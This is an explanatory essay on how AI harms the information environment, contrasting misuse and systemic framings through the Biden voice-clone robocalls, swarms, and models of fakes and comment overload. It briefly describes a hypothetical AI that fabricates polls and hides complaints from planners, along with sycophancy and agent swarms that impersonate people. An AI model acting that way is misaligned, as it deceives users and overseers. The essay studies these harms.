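# AI and the information environment: deliberate misuse and systemic harm

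## Two ways to describe the harm

The information environment is the people, media, platforms, search tools and AI systems through which a society produces, passes on and checks information. For example, a voter might hear about a candidate from a neighbour, read a newspaper's account of a debate, watch a clip that a platform recommended, and ask a chatbot whether the clip is genuine. AI systems now work in most parts of this environment. They write and summarise text, imitate voices, produce pictures and video, rank what people see, and answer questions that people used to put to a search engine.

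Researchers describe AI's harm to the information environment in two ways. Under the misuse framing, harm comes from an identifiable actor who uses AI to deceive or manipulate, or from an AI system that itself acts harmfully. Under the systemic framing, it comes from the combined effect of many uses of AI, most of them harmless on their own. People who use the misuse framing tend to look for a culprit to stop or a model to restrict, while those who use the systemic framing look at volumes, incentives and the capacity of institutions to cope. Both framings grew out of a broader argument about how to sort the risks of AI.

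### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s most writers on the subject divided those risks into accidents and misuse. The idea of an accident came from machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system, for instance when its designers train it on an objective that doesn't match what they wanted. Misuse covered cases in which a user wants something bad and the system does it.

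In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accept misuse and accidents as categories of risk but argue that the two leave too much out. Their example of misuse is a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic photo, video or recording, used for political disruption. Their example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. In both cases the analyst looks at the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system failed. The remedies also target that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on dangerous technology, and punishment of the guilty. Often the chain is much longer and offers more places to intervene.

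Structural risk arises when a technology changes the incentives and conditions under which people act, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. One proposed example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, they made war more likely even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

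Incentives also shape the technology. When an Uber test car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that better engineers might have helped, but argue that less pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit, would have helped too.

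Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a counterfactual test to tell the perspectives apart. The test is to pick the agent who seems responsible for a harm, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, and ask how likely the harm would still be if only that agent behaved differently. If the risk drops sharply, the agent is a good place to intervene. If it stays much the same, because others face the same temptations and would do something similar, stopping that agent does little to prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

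Even when changing any single agent would not prevent a risk, many agents changing together might, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe end by calling for shared norms and institutions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written by a Google DeepMind group that included Dafoe, later widened the test. It calls a harm structural if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (how far it pursues what its developers intend) or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. A harm that a developer could remove by repairing a single model therefore does not count as structural, even if no human meant it. The paper leaves structural risks out of its plan on the ground that they often call for new norms or institutions, which makes them much harder for a developer to address.

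Nobody can rerun history with one person changed, and neither version of the test defines how small a drop in risk counts as "much the same". The test works well for clear cases, but in others the answer depends on how one describes the harm, as a well-documented election fake shows.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to "save" their vote for November. The most detailed account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States.

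Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning, he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. By 10:13 Kramer had two versions of the recording, which the magician had made with ElevenLabs voice-cloning software. The work cost $150. Kramer then sent the audio and a list of likely Democratic voters to a firm that places automated calls, and told it to show the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party as the caller ID. The former chair was helping to run a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name, and spent the evening and all of the next day trying to correct the message.

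*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common estimate that the calls reached 25,000 voters. Kramer first asked for about that many ("probably 25k"), but the calling firm's records, as the FCC reports them, show 9,581 calls. Neither figure measures how many people stayed home because of the calls. The FCC did not need to find out, since the law it applied requires an intent to defraud or cause harm but does not require that the attempt succeed.

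By this test, the calls as they happened are about as clear a case of misuse as the subject offers, because they depended on one man. Without Kramer, there would have been no script, no list and no false number. Kramer himself said the magician did not know what the recording was for. The telephone companies carried it as they would any other customer's message.

A broader description of the harm is the risk that somebody fakes a politician's voice before some election. That risk would be almost the same without Kramer, because a convincing fake still costs $150 and takes a little over an hour to make. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about the level of risk, which suggests the broader description, but a prosecutor has to use the narrow one. The same phone calls can therefore support either framing, and people who cite them for one often do not say which harm they mean.

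The authorities' response fits neither framing neatly. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of 3,000 verified calls and then doubling the total for the gravity of the offence. The fine was for false caller ID, a violation that does not depend on what the call says, so Kramer could have faced the same charge if he had used a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried some of the calls onto the telephone network, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly, a measure that would also work against similar callers in future.

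Having an identifiable culprit did not guarantee a conviction or payment. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Five months after the acquittal, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters in a default judgment, because he had failed to appear. Kramer has refused to pay either the judgment or the FCC's fine, according to an Associated Press story that First Amendment Watch carried.

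By contrast, suppose a million people each use a chatbot to help write a lawful comment on a public agency's draft rule, and the agency's staff cannot read them all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this danger. Removing any one commenter or any one chatbot would not help the staff.

### Who, if anyone, means harm

Kramer said that he had acted to force new rules on AI, and compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws, but the FCC concluded that he meant to deceive voters. Intent is hard to settle even for a man who gave investigators a recorded interview, and it is harder still for a machine. The phrase "misuse by AI systems", common in discussions of AI and public debate, obscures this difficulty because it covers three different situations.

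In one kind of harm, a person with harmful intent uses AI, as Kramer did. In another, an AI system acts harmfully without anyone having told it to. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that helps to plan a city, becomes attached to its own design, persuades the planners to adopt it, fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints. There have since been real incidents of AI systems acting on their own. Harm can also occur without any person or AI system intending it, as in the pile of comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that risks of this last kind can come from systems that are helpful, harmless and compliant with policy in every exchange.

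People dispute whether the city planner's machine *intends* anything. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" in a technical sense that does not require a mind. A system causes harm knowingly if the harm has what they call an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. It is enough that researchers could detect the factor with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, even if the system cannot put the factor into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, and the harm counts only as a mistake.

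This rule is workable for engineers because it picks out the faults they can find by examining the model. It also greatly broadens the term "misalignment" to include behavior that few people would call a plan to deceive, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In a study that Shah and colleagues cite, an assistant's verdict on an argument matched the user's declared opinion 80% of the time.

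The misuse framing covers harm from a single source that somebody can identify and change. That source can be a person who uses AI to do harm or an AI system that does harm without being told to, regardless of what goes on inside the system. The systemic framing covers harm that has no such source. Sycophancy fits partly under both framings. A developer can train one model to flatter less, but any damage to what a society knows would come from a very large number of conversations, hardly any of which would do serious harm on their own.

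### The objection that real cases are mixed

The AI safety researcher David Krueger thinks that sorting harms into accidents and misuse is itself damaging. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) wrote about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning human extinction or something comparably final, and held that the large majority of it is structural, "like climate change". He argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests a villain who wanted the result. In his view, most of the danger comes from people who do not want a disaster but will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. The argument also applies to the information environment. A company that sells voice cloning without checking whose voices its customers clone does not want someone to impersonate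 a president over the phone, but it could easily foresee that this might happen.

Several researchers defended the old distinction in the comments. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to separate catastrophes that an AI system's operators desired from those they did not, because newcomers often assume the desired kind. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that "accident" invites the reply that developers should simply take more care, when their incentives will keep pushing them to take less. He said he objected to the dichotomy more than to either word. Part of the disagreement is about connotations, as Byrnes suspected, but Shah's remark also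 identifies a real problem with the systemic framing, which can obscure a careless company's responsibility.

A similar exchange took place under an earlier post. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) had described the Uber crash as having structural causes, while allowing that it could also be called an accident. A commenter objected that engineers who disable a brake must realise that the car will be less safe, so the result is a decision and not an accident. Clarke replied that when things go wrong the cause can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and "often it's a complicated mixture of all three". The thread also produced a finer scale, borrowed from law, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance that one should have known about) to the true accident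 that nobody could have expected. The careless voice-cloning company belongs somewhere in the middle of this scale, where the two-way division has no category.

Clarke and Whittlestone's post already contained the best reply to the objection, which is that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, not a category that includes only some risks. Their examples overlap on purpose. If researchers release language models because their careers reward publication, and propagandists then use the models to mass-produce falsehoods, the episode is misuse with a structural cause. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) likewise argues that structural forces lie behind accidents and misuse and help determine how severe they are, and Shah and colleagues state that their four risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. On this reading, the categories mark places along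 one causal chain. In New Hampshire the chain ends with Kramer, and further back it includes a carrier that did not know enough about its customers, a cheap and convincing voice imitation, and the public's habit of trusting caller ID.

If every risk has a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what share of the harm is structural, and Clarke and Whittlestone accept this limitation of the reply. One can still ask how much the structural causes of a given harm matter, and whether changing people's incentives would reduce it more than stopping the culprit or repairing the model. Those questions need evidence, and the answers may differ between harms.

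## How the argument moved from bad actors to the whole environment

The best-known early work on AI and security deliberately left out structural causes. Twenty-six researchers from universities, companies and research groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) in February 2018. It forecast how people might use AI to do harm over the next five years, and defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

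Brundage and colleagues' main premise was that attacks become cheaper when software replaces skilled human labour, so more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. They also expected AI to make some new kinds of attack practical, and to make attacks in general more precise and harder to trace. In politics, this meant that governments and propagandists could use AI to analyse data on whole populations, tailor propaganda to particular groups and manipulate video. They thought the danger was greatest in authoritarian states, but warned that democracies might also find it harder to keep public debate truthful. They left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

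They considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or breaks into an AI system, to undermine somebody's security. They excluded system-level threats that arise when actors without malice react to one another, such as competing developers who each cut corners on safety, but called these threats "real, important, and urgent". The early focus on bad actors was therefore a way of limiting the subject. A year later, Allan Dafoe, one of the 26, co-wrote the essay on accidents, misuse and structure.

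Two others of the 26, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote a 2020 report with Elizabeth Seger and three more colleagues for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* is about epistemic security, which a society has if it can reliably protect the processes by which its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Seger and colleagues cared about this because a democracy in a crisis, such as a pandemic, needs many people to act on the same facts at about the same time.

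They counted as threats both deliberate deceivers and "blunderers", who spread bad information in good faith. They also included conditions nobody intends, such as a shortage of attention when there is too much to read, closed groups that confirm their members' beliefs, and the growing difficulty of telling which sources deserve trust. These weaknesses let a propagandist do more damage, and they can keep a society from agreeing on the facts even when no propagandist is at work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which cites both this report and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, is part of the next stage of the argument, when writers asked whether such weaknesses could contribute to a permanent catastrophe.

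### Catastrophe by accumulation

Many writers on existential risk had treated damage to public knowledge as a separate and smaller problem. The philosopher Toby Ord saw a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in a 2023 interview that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that this division hides one of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

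Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In this account, different AI systems first do local damage, which then spreads between connected parts of society, such as markets and governments. Disruptions from different sources also make one another worse. As society becomes less able to correct the damage, each new shock becomes more likely to add to the instability than to fade.

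Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined 2040. Deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer be sure that a private message comes from a friend. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and financial markets crash. Distrust spread by fake media makes it harder to restore order, and governments fail to coordinate a response. In this story the cyberattack triggers the collapse, and the damage to the information environment removes society's means of responding.

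The scenario includes many malicious actors, such as propagandists, makers of biological weapons and whoever attacked the power grids. Accumulation therefore differs from the systemic framing as defined here, because it concerns how harms combine, whether or not anyone intended them. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread everywhere, but most of the institutions it disrupted recovered, and the hypothesis is incomplete without a reason why they would one day not recover.

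Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulation to find the critical thresholds. The paper does not estimate any of these thresholds, and until somebody does, an observer cannot tell a society approaching collapse from one in temporary trouble.

A year later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose the ability to direct its own affairs without a triggering event, a malicious actor or an AI system that sought power. In their account, economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well because people influence them in two ways. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which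 gives them an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI supplies most of the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

In this argument, the information environment is part of culture, one of the systems that could drift away from human interests as machines take over more of the writing, art and companionship. It is also how people would notice problems in the other systems and organise against them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of their growing wealth on shaping public opinion, which would help them grow further. They also stress that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the drift, and that nobody has a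 concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

Much depends on how far people's political influence comes from their labour. Rich democracies look after many people who do no paid work, especially pensioners, which suggests the link is loose. But other people's work still funds and staffs those states, so the position of pensioners is weak evidence about a world in which hardly anybody's work is needed.

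*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both scenarios, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. This assumption is more plausible in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, where the economy may keep growing, than in Kasirzadeh's, where failing power grids and broken trade would make it hard to build data centres. Gradual disempowerment has meanwhile reached a general audience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quotes the founder of a company that tracks robotics, who ranks it first among their worries.

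### From false claims to the systems that carry them

Researchers on misinformation reached a similar position by borrowing the idea of systemic risk from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others connected to it. In *Reframing misinformation as informational-systemic risk in the age of societal volatility*, Jalli (2025) argues that bad information can likewise destabilise politics, health and security together, with effects that spread well beyond the media where it began.

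Jalli argues that misleading material is a predictable result of how platforms are designed, because they rank content and sell advertising in ways that reward attention whether or not the content is true. People also often share false claims out of loyalty or a sense of belonging, Jalli adds, which limits what lessons in spotting falsehoods can achieve. Jalli also argues that false claims can do serious damage even when few people believe them, because they make it harder for everyone to find out what is true, can mislead a few officials or journalists in important positions, and take up the time of the institutions that have to rebut them. Jalli concludes that regulators should treat platforms as critical infrastructure and test them as they test banks, for example by simulating how a false election story would spread through a recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what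 a user sees.

Myanmar is the most detailed example. False stories and hate speech on Facebook helped people justify attacks on the Rohingya minority in 2017. According to Jalli, Facebook's later ban on military accounts provoked the junta to block the platform, which cut civilians off from their main means of communication while the military kept using it for propaganda. Facebook's response to one failure of the information environment thus contributed to another.

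None of this needed generative AI, and the Myanmar military was clearly a deliberate actor. Jalli's claim is about how harm spreads after someone has started it, so it is compatible with the misuse framing's account of how harm starts. Jalli also picked episodes that ended in a crisis, and these cannot show how often false stories circulate without serious consequences. Jalli links the run on Silicon Valley Bank before its collapse in 2023 to online rumours, but the bank had just announced a large loss on its bonds. Some of what its depositors were telling one another was true, and a fast network can spread panic over accurate news as well as over rumours.

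The media scholar John Wihbey had already made a case, in which AI is essential, for looking at the whole environment. He told Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, that the preoccupation with killer robots had drawn attention away from "middle tier problems" in journalism, social media and opinion polling. In one hypothetical example, a town has lost its newspaper, and an entrepreneur sets up an AI system that turns public records into local news. Residents read a story and go to the school board meeting angry. The system reports on their anger and takes it into account when choosing the next story. Nobody has lied or meant any harm, but the software's earlier choices now partly determine what the town argues about.

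Such loops are one of three mechanisms in a broader account, *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026). The paper uses the term "epistemic risks" for the ways AI could make people collectively less able to reach true beliefs, reason soundly and maintain good sources of information.

The most familiar mechanism, persuasion and manipulation, includes deliberate acts such as political manipulation and incitement to crime, but also unintended effects such as sycophancy and harm to users' mental health.

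Cognitive offloading is the practice of handing mental work to an outside tool. Yang and colleagues argue that AI allows a different kind of offloading from earlier technologies, and that people's abilities may decline as a result. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar difference with the calculator, which does the arithmetic while its user works out what to calculate and why, a part that AI systems increasingly do as well.

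The remaining mechanism is feedback loops between people and AI systems, and among AI systems, which can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on. Yang and colleagues report that this already drives homogenisation, in which people who rely on similar models come to write or think more alike, and that it may also lead to fragmentation. Both could happen at once if users of the same model grew more alike while users of different models grew apart.

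Yang and colleagues think the mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, a student who lets a chatbot do the reading gets less practice in checking claims, and so may be less resistant when the chatbot's answers are slanted, whether by accident or by design. The student then repeats the slant in essays and posts. If developers train later models on these texts, those models may present the slant as common opinion, which makes it even more persuasive.

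Every step in this chain needs its own evidence. For example, studies might show that chatbots persuade people and that people offload work to them, but not that offloading makes people easier to persuade. Loops can also correct themselves, since a student who has handed in a chatbot's mistake may check more carefully next time. Yang and colleagues themselves think AI could be an unprecedented means of improving what people know, but they do not expect this to happen by default.

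### How far the field has really moved

The 2026 International AI Safety Report offers a way to test whether research has changed as much as these works suggest. More than 100 experts prepared the report, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that theoretical and experimental work has shifted its attention from the large-scale broadcasting of misleading content towards subtler forms of manipulation, such as sycophancy and emotional exploitation. They cite eight references for this shift but do not count the field's publications. They link the shift to growth in use, noting that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year.

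The change they describe is mainly in the channel, from broadcasts to conversations. This differs from the move from the misuse framing to the systemic one. A company that pays to place its products in a chatbot's answers is still trying to influence people deliberately, and sycophancy fits partly under both framings.

The classification of risks has changed less than the research. Bengio and colleagues put "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and "risks to human autonomy" under systemic risks, along with effects on jobs. Sycophancy appears in both places, even though a chatbot that flatters its user into a false belief involves no malice. The erosion of public trust is a systemic harm, but it comes up in the chapter on malicious use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and note that much of their evidence on manipulation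 applies to other risks. The corresponding section in the 2025 edition had the narrower title "Manipulation of public opinion", so they have widened the subject while keeping it under malicious use.

The section in which a report places a harm can affect which remedies a reader finds beside it. In the section on manipulation, Bengio and colleagues discuss training models not to manipulate, monitoring their output, labelling AI content and educating users. The section on autonomy also covers educating users, and adds measures such as drills that test whether employees rely too heavily on AI. Both lists are mostly about models and their users, while a separate section covers society's resilience.

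Other taxonomies divide the topic differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled from dozens of existing frameworks, sorts risks by both cause and subject. It classifies causes by whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, and whether they do so intentionally. It lists large-scale disinformation under malicious actors, pollution of the information ecosystem under misinformation, and loss of human agency under human-computer interaction. A single campaign that floods a forum with fake posts and leaves its members unsure what to believe could come under more than one of these headings.

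These divisions affect how survey results from experts can be interpreted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants, in which experts are questioned repeatedly to see where their judgements settle. Its list of risks shares several headings with the MIT repository, and it defines false or misleading information as something that AI systems generate or spread "inadvertently". An expert who worries mainly about propagandists would have to express that worry under another heading. Experts could therefore give false information a low rating in such a survey and still be worried about deception.

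*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, defines systemic risk more inclusively, as a large-scale threat to entire societies or economies, so a deliberate campaign can contribute to one. It identifies thirteen categories of systemic risk in the literature, including information and democracy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead distinguishes risks by mechanism. It contrasts propaganda and censorship, which work in clearly identifiable ways, with a gradual "epistemic erosion" to which no single use of AI contributes much. Yet the remedies it mentions for this erosion include watermarks, records of where content came from and proofs that an account belongs to a human. These tools help people identify the source of a particular item, an approach that someone focused on misuse would also recommend.

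*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm and whether the harm is direct or results from other effects. This suits mixed cases better, although someone with a fixed budget still has to decide which dimension to act on.

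A fairly small group of people has produced much of the systemic argument. Kasirzadeh co-wrote both *AI Epistemic Risks* and the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. Kasirzadeh, Seger and two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment* belong to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by Bengio, who also signed *AI Epistemic Risks*. The number of publications therefore overstates how many researchers arrived at the argument independently, though this does not count against the argument itself.

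### Demand and distribution

Some researchers doubt that cheaper content does much additional harm, whoever produces it. In 2023, *Misinformation reloaded?* by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier examined concerns that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. Anyone who wants false stories that suit their opinions can already find more than they could read, and a small, very active minority reads most of them. Additional stories mostly go unread, because attention is scarce and most people get their news from sources they already know. On quality, they observed that a real photograph with a false caption is often convincing enough, so more polished fakes add little. Tailored messages need detailed data about individuals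 and still have to reach them, and there is only weak evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more effective.

Bengio and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. They note that distributing content often costs more than making it, that people have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in a laboratory, and that competing views may limit the influence of any one source. The New Hampshire robocalls illustrate the first point. The recording was quick and cheap to make, but Kramer still needed a list of voters and a firm to call them.

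The argument applies equally to both framings when they rest on volume alone. It undermines the fear that a propagandist with a language model will persuade a nation simply by publishing more, and the fear that synthetic text will drown out the truth simply because there is so much of it. The argument is weaker where people do not choose what to read. The officials in the example from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have to deal with every comment on their draft rule, so extra comments harm them whether or not the public wants to read them.

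Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about the constraints of demand and distribution when fake articles and images dominated the debate. Bengio and colleagues describe a move towards conversations with chatbots, and those constraints are weaker there. Someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine already wants an answer, and the company that runs the chatbot already has a way to deliver it, so a slanted answer does not need to compete with other posts for attention. People may still ask chatbots mostly about matters on which the answers are sound, or discount what they hear, but only evidence about actual use can settle whether they do.

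### The malicious actor returns

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, returned the focus to deliberate deception. It defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals with little human supervision. The agents vary their tone and content, work across several platforms and adjust to the reactions they get. Older networks of automated accounts tended to repeat the same messages, which helped platforms find them. Members of a swarm could each write differently, take part in ordinary conversations for months and bring up politics only occasionally.

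The argument rests on the fact that people judge what is normal or true partly by what others around them seem to think. Agreement among many people is informative when they have reached their views independently, and a swarm imitates that independence. If a single operator runs forty accounts that pose as neighbours in a local group, and those accounts gradually come to oppose a new clinic, a real member may conclude that the town is against it. Schroeder and colleagues consider this manufactured consensus more dangerous than any individual false claim. A fact-checker can rebut a false claim, but the accounts in a swarm need not say anything false except about who they are.

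The swarm is also a partial answer to the sceptics, because it does not rely on strangers to seek out its content. Its agents pose as members of communities that already have an audience, where they can test messages on a small scale and drop those that fail. But to reach that audience, the operator still needs accounts that the platform does not remove, and the agents have to win acceptance from people who may know one another offline. Schroeder and colleagues built their forecast from separate findings about persuasion, coordination and imitation. They make a good case that such operations are feasible, but leave open how much the operations would change opinions in a real community.

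Although the article starts from a malicious actor, much of the harm it describes would spread through the whole information environment. Swarms could fill the web with text meant to enter the training data of future models, and chatbots could then repeat an operator's claims to people who never encountered the swarm. People who learn that such swarms exist may also begin to doubt that genuine crowds are real. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study misinformation, signed both this article and *AI Epistemic Risks*, so they evidently considered the two compatible.

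Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test has a mixed result here, as it did for the faked presidential voice. Stopping the operator would end a particular swarm, but as the tools become cheaper, someone else could soon build another. Schroeder and colleagues therefore aim many of their proposals at the places where swarms would operate. They want platforms to look continuously for statistically unlikely coordination and to run simulated attacks before elections. They also propose an international observatory to collect and share evidence of AI influence.

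## Models of how harmless content can add up to harm

A swarm has an operator, so the harm it does still begins with somebody's intention. Researchers can use small mathematical models to check whether harm can also arise without anyone intending it. They state every assumption, then change one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

### When real evidence persuades less

Suppose a video appears to show a mayor taking a bribe. Before seeing it, a resident thinks it as likely as not that the mayor took one, a prior probability of 0.5. If the mayor did, there is a 0.8 chance that a video would come out. If not, there is some chance *f* that a convincing fake would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the resident's belief after seeing the video:

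(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × *f*)

The video raises the resident's belief to about 0.99 if fakes appear 1% of the time, but only to 0.67 if they appear 40% of the time.

The resident has not believed a fake in either case, and 0.67 is the right probability to assign when fakes are that common. The damage is that a genuine video no longer settles the question. It used to favour guilt by 80 to 1 and now favours it by 2 to 1, so it would take seven such videos to provide as much evidence as one did before. The seven would also have to be independent, which they may not be, since one forger could make them all.

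A guilty mayor can benefit from this without faking anything. If residents vote a mayor out only when they are at least 90% sure of guilt, a genuine video is enough as long as *f* stays below about 9%. Above that, the mayor can call the video a fake and stay in office. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named this the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. The same doubt also protects an innocent mayor from a forged video.

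Most AI-generated video does not affect *f*, the chance of a convincing fake of this particular event. Even a million synthetic cat videos would not change it. But residents do not know *f* and have to guess it, perhaps from how often they see synthetic video of any kind. If so, harmless clips could raise their guess to 40% while the true figure was still 1%, and they would then wrongly doubt good evidence. Experiments would be needed to show whether people reason this way.

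The best objection to this model is that people rarely judge a video by itself. Suppose a newspaper publishes every genuine video it receives and catches 19 of every 20 fakes. Even with *f* at 40%, a fake then gets into the paper only 2% of the time, and a reader who sees the video there can be about 98% sure. The video regains most of its old value, but that value now depends on the newspaper's checks and on whether residents trust them. Checks are also slow, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress, while fakes are quick to make. In March 2022, Ukrainian officials soon exposed a crude fake of President Zelenskyy calling for surrender, but doing so took their attention during the chaotic first weeks of the invasion.

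### More than anyone can read

Models of congestion start from this shortage of attention. Suppose the agency discussed earlier receives 2,000 genuine comments on its draft rule, and its staff have time to read 1,000, which they pick at random. Each comment has a 50% chance of being read. If 18,000 AI-generated comments also arrive and the staff cannot tell them from the rest, a genuine comment's chance falls to 5%, and the staff read about 100 genuine comments instead of 1,000.

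The extra comments could also come from the original commenters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the situation to a congestion game, in which many people share a limited resource and each person's use leaves less for the others. If one of the 2,000 commenters uses a chatbot to send ten different versions, the staff will almost certainly read at least one. If everybody does the same, the agency again has 20,000 comments, and each person's chance of having at least one read drops to 40%, which is lower than when everyone sent one. But anyone who goes back to sending a single comment has only a 5% chance, so nobody has a reason to stop.

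Before AI, the effort of writing usually limited how many letters and requests officials received. But after the 2020 election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Officials also took a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cared about the matter and knew something about it. AI makes that sign less reliable, even when every letter comes from a real citizen.

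If a software filter catches 90% of the generated comments and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine ones, 1,800 of each remain, and a genuine comment's overall chance of reaching a reader recovers only to 25%. Real filters may do worse, because detectors become less reliable when someone paraphrases or lightly edits the text. An agency could instead demand more complicated forms or charge for faster handling, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect such barriers to favour people with the resources to get past them.

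If the agency uses AI to read everything, the limit of 1,000 no longer applies. The software then strongly influences who gets heard, and any bias in it affects every comment. A summary that gives each comment equal weight would mostly reflect the generated ones, because they make up nine tenths of the total. The agency could avoid that by asking for a list of distinct arguments, regardless of how many people made each one.

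This remedy points to a weakness in the model. Officials may need to read an argument only once, because a public consultation is not a vote. If 200 of the genuine comments make the same point, staff who read only 5% of the pile will almost certainly see it. But if only one comment, from a farmer, warns that the rule would contaminate a local well, they have a 95% chance of missing it. Officials are therefore most likely to miss information that few people submit, and AI-assisted reading solves the problem only if the software flags the comment about the well as important.

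Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also suggest replacing open comment submissions. Participants could vote on one another's short statements on a platform that rewards statements with support from opposing groups. Alternatively, officials could consult a panel of randomly selected citizens. Either way, organisers would still need a way to check that participants are real people.

### Models that learn from models

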